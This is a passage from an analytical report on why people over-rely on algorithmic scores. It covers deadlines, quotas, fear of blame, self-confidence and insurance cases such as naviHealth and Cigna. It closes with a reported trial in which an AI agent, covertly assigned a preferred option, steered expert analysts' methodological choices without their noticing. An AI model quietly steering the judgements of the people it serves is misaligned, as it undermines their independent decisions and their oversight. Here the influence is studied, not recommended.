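The 80 per cent in the pooled analysis also doesn't match the 72.3 per cent in Study 2, although only Study 2 had a time limit. The two analyses may treat people who ran out of time differently. The researchers scored running out of time as a wrong answer, so some of the loss in accuracy came from people who never submitted an answer.

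### Why the experiments disagree

Earlier research was also divided. According to Rosbach and colleagues' review, some researchers found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and others that they relied on it less. The review also describes *Deciding Fast and Slow*, which found that people predicting students' performance with AI help stayed closer to the system's answer when they had less time. A study of consumers' price judgements found no such effect.

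A ceiling effect could explain Shaw and Nave's result. Their participants followed about three-quarters of the wrong advice even with unlimited time, compared with 41 per cent of the poor recommendations in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. The few who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers may have known the problems well enough to do so in 30 seconds. But a ceiling effect would not explain why participants didn't consult the chatbot more often under the deadline, since they opened it on only about half of the problems.

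The time needed to use the chatbot explains this better. A participant had to open it, type a question and read the reply within the 30 seconds. The proposed mechanism assumes that the system's answer is the quickest one available. That was true for the pathologists and for the people who saw a recommendation with each alien puzzle, but not for somebody with an empty chat window. A deadline may therefore increase reliance on a score that is already on the screen more than on one the person has to request. No experiment here tested that directly, and the time needed to ask doesn't explain why people who had already received the chatbot's wrong answer were no more likely to follow it.

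Expertise may explain why the countdown had so little effect on the pathologists. Pathologists normally make these estimates quickly by eye, so ten seconds may not have constrained them much. The participants treating aliens had to work through unfamiliar rules, and their unaided accuracy fell by 15 points when the timers were on. Experience also seemed to make the pathologists rely less on the system. Reliance was about 0.06 lower for each step up a four-step scale of years in the job, the same size as the increase under the countdown. Expertise is a less likely explanation for the difference between the alien and chatbot experiments. Neither recruited experts, although Swaroop and colleagues excluded people who failed a set of practice puzzles, and the deadline reduced unaided accuracy by about the same amount in both.

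Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's recommendation may matter too, although Swaroop and colleagues' own figures leave this uncertain. They describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people gave a first answer, saw an AI recommendation and then gave a final answer. Giving people less time to look at the case before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and giving them less time for the final answer usually reduced it. We would expect this if people fall back on whichever answer they already have. Many of Shaw and Nave's participants probably had a tempting answer in mind before they opened the chatbot. But when the chatbot was faulty, it gave that same answer, so falling back on intuition would have looked the same as following the chatbot.

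The pathologists' results are harder to explain this way. They had judged each image two weeks earlier, but in the second round they saw the system's estimate before they answered. Based on order alone, we would therefore expect more negative consultations under the countdown. The study more likely failed to find them because it had few cases and used a single cut-off to decide which estimates were correct.

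These results make it hard to blame a particular mistake on a deadline. Suppose a doctor had 30 seconds to review a wrong recommendation and accepted it. Her hospital would need to know how often doctors accept the same recommendation with more time, since people often follow wrong advice without any deadline. It would also need to know whether 30 seconds was enough to read the part of the record that contradicted the recommendation. If it wasn't, she had no real chance to recognise the mistake, and calling it over-reliance would blame her for a limit that somebody else set.

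## Quotas, the cost of checking and the fear of blame

Under a daily quota, any extra time a claims handler spends on one claim has to come from the others. If nobody rewards her for catching a wrong score, and her manager asks awkward questions whenever she overrules one, she may decide to accept the scores. Incentives can make her follow a score she believes is wrong, whereas clear prose or a label saying "AI" can only affect her decision by changing what she thinks of the score.

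### When a check is worth making

Most checks find nothing, because most scores are right. A person who weighs costs against benefits will therefore check a score only if:

chance the score is wrong × chance a check finds the error × gain from correcting it > cost of the check

Suppose an insurer's score is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, a check finds 60 per cent of the errors, and each error does $2,000 of harm. A check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60 to the insurer on average. If each check takes $20 of the handler's time, the insurer should want her to check every claim.

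But the handler doesn't bear the $2,000 loss. If correcting an error is worth $100 to her, perhaps in credit from her manager, a check is worth only 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3. She will skip it if avoiding the effort or the delay to her quota is worth more than that to her. If she bears the full $20 cost of a check herself, it is worthwhile for her only when the score has at least a one in three chance of being wrong. The insurer would want a check whenever that chance is above 1.7 per cent. She may still look into the most suspicious claims, but she will accept many scores that the insurer would want her to check.

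Skipping checks is sometimes sensible for the insurer too. If the score is wrong on only 1 per cent of claims, a check saves $12 on average and costs $20. A handler who checked nothing in 1,000 claims would accept ten wrong scores, including six that she could have caught. Accepting those six is over-reliance in the strict sense, but preventing it would cost $20,000 and save $12,000.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. In the first example, suppose that checking leads the handler to overturn 2 per cent of the correct scores, and each of these mistakes also costs $2,000. The average loss per check is 0.95 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $38, so a check is worth $22 instead of $60, barely more than it costs.

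*Throughput pressure* is pressure from quotas, caseloads or productivity targets, and it makes time for each check harder to find. Suppose a handler works eight hours a day, a routine claim takes eight minutes, and a careful check takes another twenty. A quota of 40 claims leaves her time for eight checks, a quota of 50 leaves time for four, and a quota of 60 leaves none. A moderate quota may do little harm if she checks the right claims, but at 60 every check puts her behind.

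### Mazes and bonuses

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 online participants. In most of them, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

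The first study varied the size of the maze. People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than in small ones (10 by 10). Other participants also saw the suggested route highlighted, and if the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. Highlighting made no reliable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 by 50), where it saved people the most work.

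Some participants got the explanation as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who saw the route highlighted. In a small follow-up, 15 people saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall, and they accepted no wrong suggestions.

The researchers had 114 people solve the largest mazes, with a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People over-relied less when they earned 50 cents. Highlighting the route, which made checking easier, seems to have helped more, with an estimated effect of 2.47 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with 0.93 for the larger bonus.

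These results fit the formula well, though highlighting probably changed two of its terms, because it made checking take less effort and made the error easier to find. A route through a wall proves the suggestion is wrong, and a loan officer rarely finds anything so conclusive in a file. For the bonus, the researchers reported only how many wrong suggestions people accepted, so people may have become better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, or they may just have rejected more of both. This is less of a concern for highlighting, which also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes.

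The formula may also explain why payments helped so little in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with questions about films. The participants had no film to check the advice against. If a check is unlikely to find the error, a reward for finding it gives people little reason to try.

### Who gets the blame

A check often leaves the reviewer suspicious but not certain. If she follows the score and it is wrong, she can share the blame with the software and with whoever bought it. If she overrides it and it was right, the mistake is hers alone. Let *q* be the chance that the score is wrong, given everything she has found. If she only wants to avoid blame, she will override the score when:

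q × blame for following a wrong score > (1 − q) × blame for overriding a right score

If following a wrong score brings as much blame as overriding a right one, she overrides whenever she thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a right score brings four times as much blame, she overrides only when she thinks the chance that the score is wrong is above 80 per cent. She will then follow a score that she thinks has a 70 per cent chance of being wrong.

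Fear of blame can therefore cause over-reliance, not just more deference. The extra scores she now accepts each have a 50 to 80 per cent chance of being wrong. If she judges these chances well, most of the scores will be wrong, and accepting them will lose her more right answers than it gains.

Overriding a score is riskier for the person doing it when other people would be able to see the mistake. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, mistakes in many of these jobs are visible only when the decision was lenient. People find out if a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a harmless defendant kept in jail would have been safe to release. A judge therefore risks more blame by overriding a harsh score than by overriding a lenient one. This would help explain why staff at the Allegheny County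 hotline were worse at catching risk scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Researchers can rarely separate the effect of blame from the effect of information, because a score usually introduces both at once. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in Kentucky where blame and information came at different times.

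Within a day of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money bail to leave jail. The officer had already filled in a checklist that gave points for factors such as missed court dates and previous convictions, and could tell the judge whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The law did not change the checklist or recommend anything for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

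With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges already had access to the risk level, so the recommendation should not have changed their decisions if they had used it only as information about risk.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of them may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, Albright concludes that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk line by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, from a base of 16 per cent. The rate also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors,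 whom judges could easily have recognised as low risk without a checklist.

Albright argues that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less damaging for the judge. In an interview with McKay, Albright says that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". People who go against a tool can get more of the blame. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

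The Kentucky data show that the recommendation influenced judges beyond the information it gave them about risk, but they don't show that fear of blame was the reason. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. To isolate the effect of blame, a researcher would need to vary who is held responsible for a mistake while keeping the recommendation the same.

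Even after the law, the judges set money bail for more than half of the defendants whom it recommended releasing without money bail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied enormously in how closely they followed such recommendations, and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The finding on incarceration is compatible with Albright's result, because defendants who can pay money bail are also released.

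Following the recommendation more often might even have improved the judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The argument that fear of blame causes over-reliance depends on people being able to tell when a score is probably wrong. If these judges couldn't, some fear of overriding the algorithm might have led them to better decisions.

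### Predicted discharge dates at naviHealth

Employers can also penalize disagreement directly. The American insurer UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with others in a database of six million. A case manager gathers the records and recommends either more care or an end to payment, and a naviHealth physician makes the final decision.

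Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health-news outlet, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees for a 2023 series of articles, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. According to the documents, case managers had a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days in 2022, and within less than 1 per cent in 2023. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 target was to keep their combined stays under 101 days.

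The target left very little room for exceptions. A nursing-home association told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those 16 days would use up the 1 per cent allowance for 1,600 predicted days, or about 94 patients at 17 days each, unless other patients left early. The extension would count against the target even if the case manager had an excellent reason for it.

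NaviHealth acknowledged the target, but a spokesperson told STAT that it was one of several performance measures and that the company did not apply it to the care of individual patients. UnitedHealth said that its medical directors based denials on Medicare's rules, and that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. But former employees said that supervisors concentrated on the length-of-stay figures, and that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this target, and for filing paperwork late.

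Lynch blamed her caseload for the late paperwork. Another case manager, who had 27 patients and had recently had 40 in one week, said it was impossible to gather everything each case needed. The physicians may not have checked much either. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept rejecting their requests for longer stays, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said that it didn't know of this complaint and that it trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

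The case managers who spoke to STAT mostly describe compliance rather than automation bias, because they had looked at the evidence and knew why they disagreed. The one with 27 patients was immediately sceptical when the software predicted a 17-day stay for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. Others argued for longer stays and lost. Several thought the software was useful and objected only to the way managers applied it.

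The physicians' beliefs are less clear. They may have trusted the prediction, left the files unread, or sincerely disagreed with the case managers about what Medicare covers. STAT's evidence also comes from only a few former employees, and unhappy ones are more likely to talk to reporters.

Judges have found some of the resulting decisions wrong. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The software predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the predicted date. Two appeals failed before a judge ruled that her treatment should be paid for in full. But the ruling concerned her need for care, so it doesn't establish that the prediction caused the denial.

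For the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), Democratic staff investigated UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers. According to an account in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025), they found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7 to 22.7 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. Axios (2024) reports that the rates increased as the company introduced automated processes.

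These figures are weaker evidence about nH Predict than they look. They count requests for advance approval, whereas the 1 per cent target concerned how long patients stayed in a nursing home. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute-care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use the tool. The ninefold rise is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong or what caused them. Senators from both parties have since asked the three insurers for more records, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

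A lawsuit filed in November 2023 may produce better evidence. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians, although its plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth says the case rests on a "faulty premise", because it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

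No court has yet decided who is right. In March 2026, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later in an order on evidence, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation and pay of the case managers and physicians who made recommendations about post-acute care. UnitedHealth says it began using the tool in July 2019, so these documents could show whether incentives changed when it did. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of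 Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### Denials in batches at Cigna

Case managers at naviHealth studied each patient but struggled to act on what they found, while doctors at Cigna, another American insurer, reportedly signed denials without studying the claims. Cigna's PxDx software checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on the list that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If it isn't, the software flags the claim, and a company doctor signs the denial.

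In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through the system over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters doctors could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds.

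Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, not artificial intelligence, and that it speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. This does distinguish it from naviHealth, where a denial could end a patient's stay, but a Cigna patient may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, alleging that it had denied claims without the individual review it owed them.

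Cheap claims may not justify a careful check. Suppose a test costs $100, the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a doctor who reads the file catches 90 per cent of the errors. Reading the file is then worth $4.50 on average, which pays for very little of a doctor's time. An insurer could reasonably decide to automate such decisions and handle mistakes on appeal. But then the doctor's signature is misleading, because it suggests somebody has considered the claim.

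The doctors may have believed that the matching rule was sound, but they can hardly have formed a view on a particular denial if they spent only 1.2 seconds on it. Asking them to be more sceptical of the software would achieve nothing unless Cigna also gave them time to open the files.

### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

In Poland, where labour offices began sorting unemployed people by computer in 2014, it is harder to tell whether clerks believed the results or merely complied with them. Clerks asked each person a fixed set of questions, and the software used the answers to assign one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the office could offer. People in the third profile, whom the software rated furthest from finding work, could get very little.

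Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system with Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation. He says this was because clerks lacked time to review the results, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and thought the process was objective.

Clerks may keep a profile they think is wrong because they are short of time or afraid of a supervisor, or they may see nothing to correct because they consider the software objective. The override rate doesn't show which of these happened, or how often clerks disagreed with a profile. If they privately disagreed with 2 per cent of the profiles and changed 1 per cent, they gave way half the time, but if they disagreed with 20 per cent, they gave way 19 times out of 20. Some disagreements may also have left no override in the records, because clerks entered the answers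 themselves, as Spanish police officers do with VioGén.

Poland's government abolished profiling in 2019 for reasons that had little to do with the clerks. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in June 2018 that the data the system used had to be set out in an act of parliament, not a minister's regulation. If the government had kept the system and wanted clerks to correct more profiles, it would first have needed to know which of Niklas's reasons mattered most. Training in the software's weaknesses might help clerks who thought the software was objective, but it would do little for those who doubted a profile and were afraid to change it.

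## Doubt in one's own judgement

A Polish clerk could keep a profile she thought was wrong because she feared her supervisor. Self-doubt might lead another clerk to do the same, because she assumes that when she and the software disagree, the mistake is probably hers.

*Self-confidence* here means a person's own estimate of how likely they are to be right on a task without help. It differs from *skill*, which is how often they are right, and from trust in the system. A radiologist who reads 85 of every 100 scans correctly may believe she reads only 65 correctly, whether or not she trusts the software. In practice the three are hard to separate, because skilled people tend to be more confident, and people who have just watched a system outperform them may trust it more and themselves less.

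### When to give way

In a 1994 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant while the researchers introduced faults. They could control the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller. People tended to use the automatic controller when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to control the pumps by hand when it didn't.

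This is a sensible way to choose if both beliefs are accurate. Suppose the radiologist has to say whether each scan shows a fracture, so there are only two possible answers. She is right 85 per cent of the time, but believes she is right 65 per cent of the time. The system is right 75 per cent of the time, and she knows this. If their errors are independent, 400 scans divide up as follows:

| | What happens | What she expects |
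|---|---|---|
| Both right | 255 | 195 |
| She is right, the system is wrong | 85 | 65 |
| She is wrong, the system is right | 45 | 105 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 35 |

She and the system disagree on 130 scans, and she is right on 85 of them, or about 65 per cent. But she expects to disagree with it on 170 scans and to be right on only 65 of those, or 38 per cent. When they disagree, she therefore thinks the system is more likely to be right, and gives way. (It is a coincidence that 65 per cent is both her estimate of her own accuracy and her true chance of being right in a disagreement.)

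If *p* is her accuracy and *s* is the system's, the general formula is:

chance she is right when they disagree = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + s(1 − p)]

The result is above 50 per cent whenever *p* is larger than *s*. So when there are two options and the errors are independent, comparing her trust in the score with her confidence in her own judgement leads to the right decision, as long as both estimates are roughly accurate.

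By always giving way, the radiologist gets 300 scans right instead of 340, because she corrects 45 mistakes but abandons 85 correct answers. Those 85 negative consultations are over-reliance in the strict sense, since she had already worked out the right answer.

Her doubt matters only because it puts her estimate of her own accuracy below the system's 75 per cent. If she believed she was right 76 per cent of the time, she would still be underestimating herself, but she would keep all her answers and lose no accuracy.

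This sort of doubt also makes her defer to the system as readily when it is right as when it is wrong, so it lowers her accuracy only because she is more accurate than the system. A colleague who really is right 65 per cent of the time would get 40 more answers correct with the same doubt.

Doubt about particular scans can be useful even to a skilled radiologist. Suppose she is right on 95 per cent of 300 easy scans and 55 per cent of 100 hard ones, or 340 out of 400. If an automated system is right on 75 per cent of each kind, she would get 360 right (285 + 75) by keeping her own answers on the easy scans and following the system on the hard ones. To do this, she needs to know which scans are hard for her, which she can't tell from her overall accuracy.

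She could discover her mistake without learning any of the right answers. She expected to disagree with the system on 170 of the 400 scans, but they disagreed on only 130, and that gap is too large to be chance. Either she or the system must be better than she thought. After only 40 scans, she would have seen 13 disagreements instead of the expected 17, which could easily be luck. The calculation also works only if her errors and the system's are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, and she will look more accurate than she is.

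### Blaming oneself for the system's mistakes

Chong and colleagues (2022) had people solve chess puzzles with suggestions from an AI system. People's decisions to accept or reject its moves depended on their confidence in themselves rather than their confidence in the system. When the system performed badly, people often blamed themselves and went on relying on it.

This could become a vicious circle. A player who accepts a bad move and loses can conclude that the system is weak, or that she should have noticed the mistake. If she blames herself, she loses confidence and becomes more likely to accept the next bad move. Dietvorst and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their participants turned against a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. Perhaps it mattered that those participants watched the model make its own forecasts, whereas the chess players had to approve each move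 and so shared responsibility for the error.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, found a similar link between self-doubt and seeking advice. They asked 200 Americans to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and offered them a plan from GPT-4. People who asked for the plan had less confidence in their own ability, and more in the AI system, than those who declined it. But people who are bad at planning events have good reason both to doubt themselves and to ask for help, so the link doesn't show that doubt alone made them ask.

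Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who had scored better in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. This fits the idea that self-confidence protects people from bad advice, but a high practice score is also a sign of skill, and people who are good at identifying aircraft should switch less however confident they feel.

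The same study found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience tended to over-rely on it. This tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI might therefore raise people's trust in a system before they learn when it fails.

None of these studies changed people's self-confidence while keeping their skill the same. In a better test, researchers would tell a random half of the participants that they had done well in practice and the other half that they had done badly, regardless of their real scores. If the second group then abandoned more correct answers, doubt would have to be the reason.

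### What experience protects

Experienced people could resist wrong scores because they can see the mistake, or because they are surer of themselves. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) with the 27 radiologists mentioned earlier offers some evidence on this. The researchers gave the radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram, on the standard scale of how suspicious it looks, and told them the suggestions came from an AI system, which was actually simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

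| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers did slightly better than the others on the mammograms where the suggestion was right. If experience had only made them more stubborn, they would have rejected more of these suggestions too, and done worse. They were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which points to skill. Moderate experience gave little protection, although the five-point difference from the beginners is very uncertain because each group had so few readers.

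Confidence may still have contributed. The very experienced readers probably reached the right category by themselves more often, and then had to decide whether to keep it. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, nobody knows how many readers in each group would have been right alone, or how many of those changed their answer to match the suggestion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare beginners and experts who all started with the right answer. If the experts still changed their answers less often, confidence would be a more likely explanation, though experts might also have better reasons for their answers.

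Relying on a system can also erode the skill that protects people from over-relying on it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students who used an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better during practice sessions, but 17 per cent worse than the control group once the tutor was gone. If the same happens at work, people who defer to a score because they wrongly doubt themselves may get less practice, until their doubt is justified. This is only a possibility, because students who are learning a subject are not a close match for radiologists who already know theirs.

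### Confident people who ignore good advice

Overconfidence causes the opposite error. Suppose another radiologist is right 65 per cent of the time but believes he is right 85 per cent of the time, and uses the same system. When they disagree, he thinks he has a 65 per cent chance of being right, but his real chance is 38 per cent. He keeps all his answers and gets 260 of the 400 scans right, when he could have got 300 by following the system. His colleague lost the same number of correct answers, 40, through doubt.

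According to Koch, *Knowing About Knowing* found in an experiment with 249 participants that people who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on the system. Overconfidence might also help explain why the national security staff in Logg and colleagues' research discounted algorithmic advice, which made them less accurate. Koch also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that people relied on AI more sensibly when their self-confidence matched their accuracy.

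Self-confidence is therefore not a cure for over-reliance. If a hospital persuaded both radiologists to trust their own judgement, the woman who doubted herself would keep 40 correct answers that she otherwise gives up, but the man who already ignored the system would not improve. Persuading both to be humbler would help him but not her.

Self-confidence may also affect how carefully people check. Lee and colleagues, whose survey Koch summarises, asked 319 office and professional workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating the AI's output, and those who trusted the AI more reported putting in less. A confident person may therefore check more and also be slower to change her mind afterwards. But the survey relied on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and overconfident people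 may well exaggerate how carefully they check.

### When the system changes a person's confidence

People can compare their trust in a system with their confidence in themselves more reliably if they form the two beliefs separately. Recent experiments suggest that they often don't, because the system's confidence affects their own. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgements rose and fell with the confidence an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident system remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Telling people whether they had been right reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

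Advice can raise people's confidence in themselves even when they didn't ask for it. Colombatto and colleagues ran a second study with 300 people, again about planning events, and randomly chose who saw the AI system's plan. Those who saw it ended up more confident in the system and in themselves. Because the choice was random, the difference can't be due to more confident people choosing to read the plan.

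Some of that extra confidence may have been reasonable, since people who used the advice wrote more detailed plans. But the researchers had removed one important step from each of the system's plans, and people who used those plans did not check them thoroughly and missed the omission. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error when their monitoring aid gave no alert. The participants knew from the instructions that the system could make mistakes, and each could win $10 for the most complete plan of an event.

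People can do better work while judging it less accurately. In experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, which Koch considers the central evidence on this point, people solved logic problems from law-school admission tests. With a language model's help, they scored about 3 points above a standard baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, but with the model's help this pattern flattened or disappeared. A manager therefore couldn't assume that the most confident team member needed the least checking.

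These results complicate the idea that doubt causes over-reliance. A person may start with little confidence, ask for advice, adopt it, and end up confident. Participants given wrong AI advice on questions about films, for instance, were far more confident than those who did not get it. A survey taken at the end would miss any earlier doubt. A firm that wants to know whether staff defer because they doubt themselves has to measure their confidence before they see the score.

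Confidence could presumably fall too. A radiologist who works for months with a system that marks every finding as uncertain might begin to doubt her own readings, even though her skill hasn't changed. She might then defer too easily to the next system. This remains a guess, because the lasting effect Koch reports concerns confident systems.

### Fifty analysts and an AI agent

A randomised trial by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the hardest case for any explanation based on doubt. Anthropic reported it in the post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* in late October 2026. The participants were professional analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what). Fifty of them used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to assess an advice service at a fictional farming cooperative. They then had to recommend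 whether the cooperative should extend the service to all its farms or end it.

On the way, each analyst had to make four decisions about method. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

- measure success by crop yield per hectare, or by yield for each unit of operating cost
- compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences between them, or compare how much their results changed over time
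- assess the effect on all the cooperative's farms, or only on those enrolled in the service
- count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more

An analyst could defend either option in each case, but the choice could decide the outcome. Suppose that farms with the service grew 5 per cent more per hectare and spent 4 per cent more on running costs. Productivity would be 5 per cent higher per hectare but only about 1 per cent higher relative to cost. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of roughly 3 to 4 per cent, so the service would pass only if productivity were measured per hectare.

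In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a coin flip to choose which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision, without telling the analysts. The agent had to make the best case it could for that option without misrepresenting the data, and had to drop the option if the evidence went against it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time.

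Choices matched the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, but chance alone would have produced a match half the time, so the agent did not change 86 per cent of the decisions. One simple reading is that 72 of every 100 choices followed the agent whichever option it favoured, and the other 28 ignored it. Half of those 28 would match by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86. Agreement across the four decisions ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to assess to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report.

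Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report on the trial, these analysts changed their choice in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. The 6 per cent figure shows that they rarely changed their minds without being challenged.

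### Influence without doubt or error

Little in the results suggests that the analysts lacked confidence in themselves. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. Just over half of the analysts who answered a survey afterwards rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. According to Mediafax, analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident in their conclusions as those who didn't.

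The trial had only 50 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference between confident and doubtful analysts. The analysts also rated their confidence in conclusions they had already reached. Advice can raise confidence, so some may have felt quite unsure when the agent advised them.

Still, an analyst could behave as these analysts did without doubting herself. If she is certain of her own expertise and also certain that both options are sound, she sees no loss in taking the one the agent suggests. The fracture calculation doesn't apply here, because it depends on one of two conflicting answers being wrong.

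The trial measured deference, or at least influence, but for the same reason it can't show over-reliance as this report defines it. An analyst who moved from one defensible option to another did not follow a wrong output, and her change of mind was not a negative consultation. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance assume that a right answer exists.

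The analysts may also have had good reasons to shift their views. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article on the trial, argues that following a persuasive and methodologically sound case is not the same as giving up one's intellectual independence. This seems right but incomplete, because a coin toss decided which side the agent mostly presented to each analyst. An analyst whose coin had landed the other way would have heard an equally honest case for the other option, and would probably have accepted that instead.

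This helps explain why experience gave no protection in Anthropic's trial. In the mammogram study, the very experienced readers did better because there was an error to see. Anthropic's trial had no error, so skill at spotting errors couldn't help. Together, the two results are some evidence that experience protects people through skill more than through confidence. If experts held on to their opinions more firmly, the experienced analysts should have resisted the agent too.

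The 86 per cent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect. An agent that mentioned both options, or leaned only slightly towards one, would presumably have had less influence. The researchers also tested only one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8.

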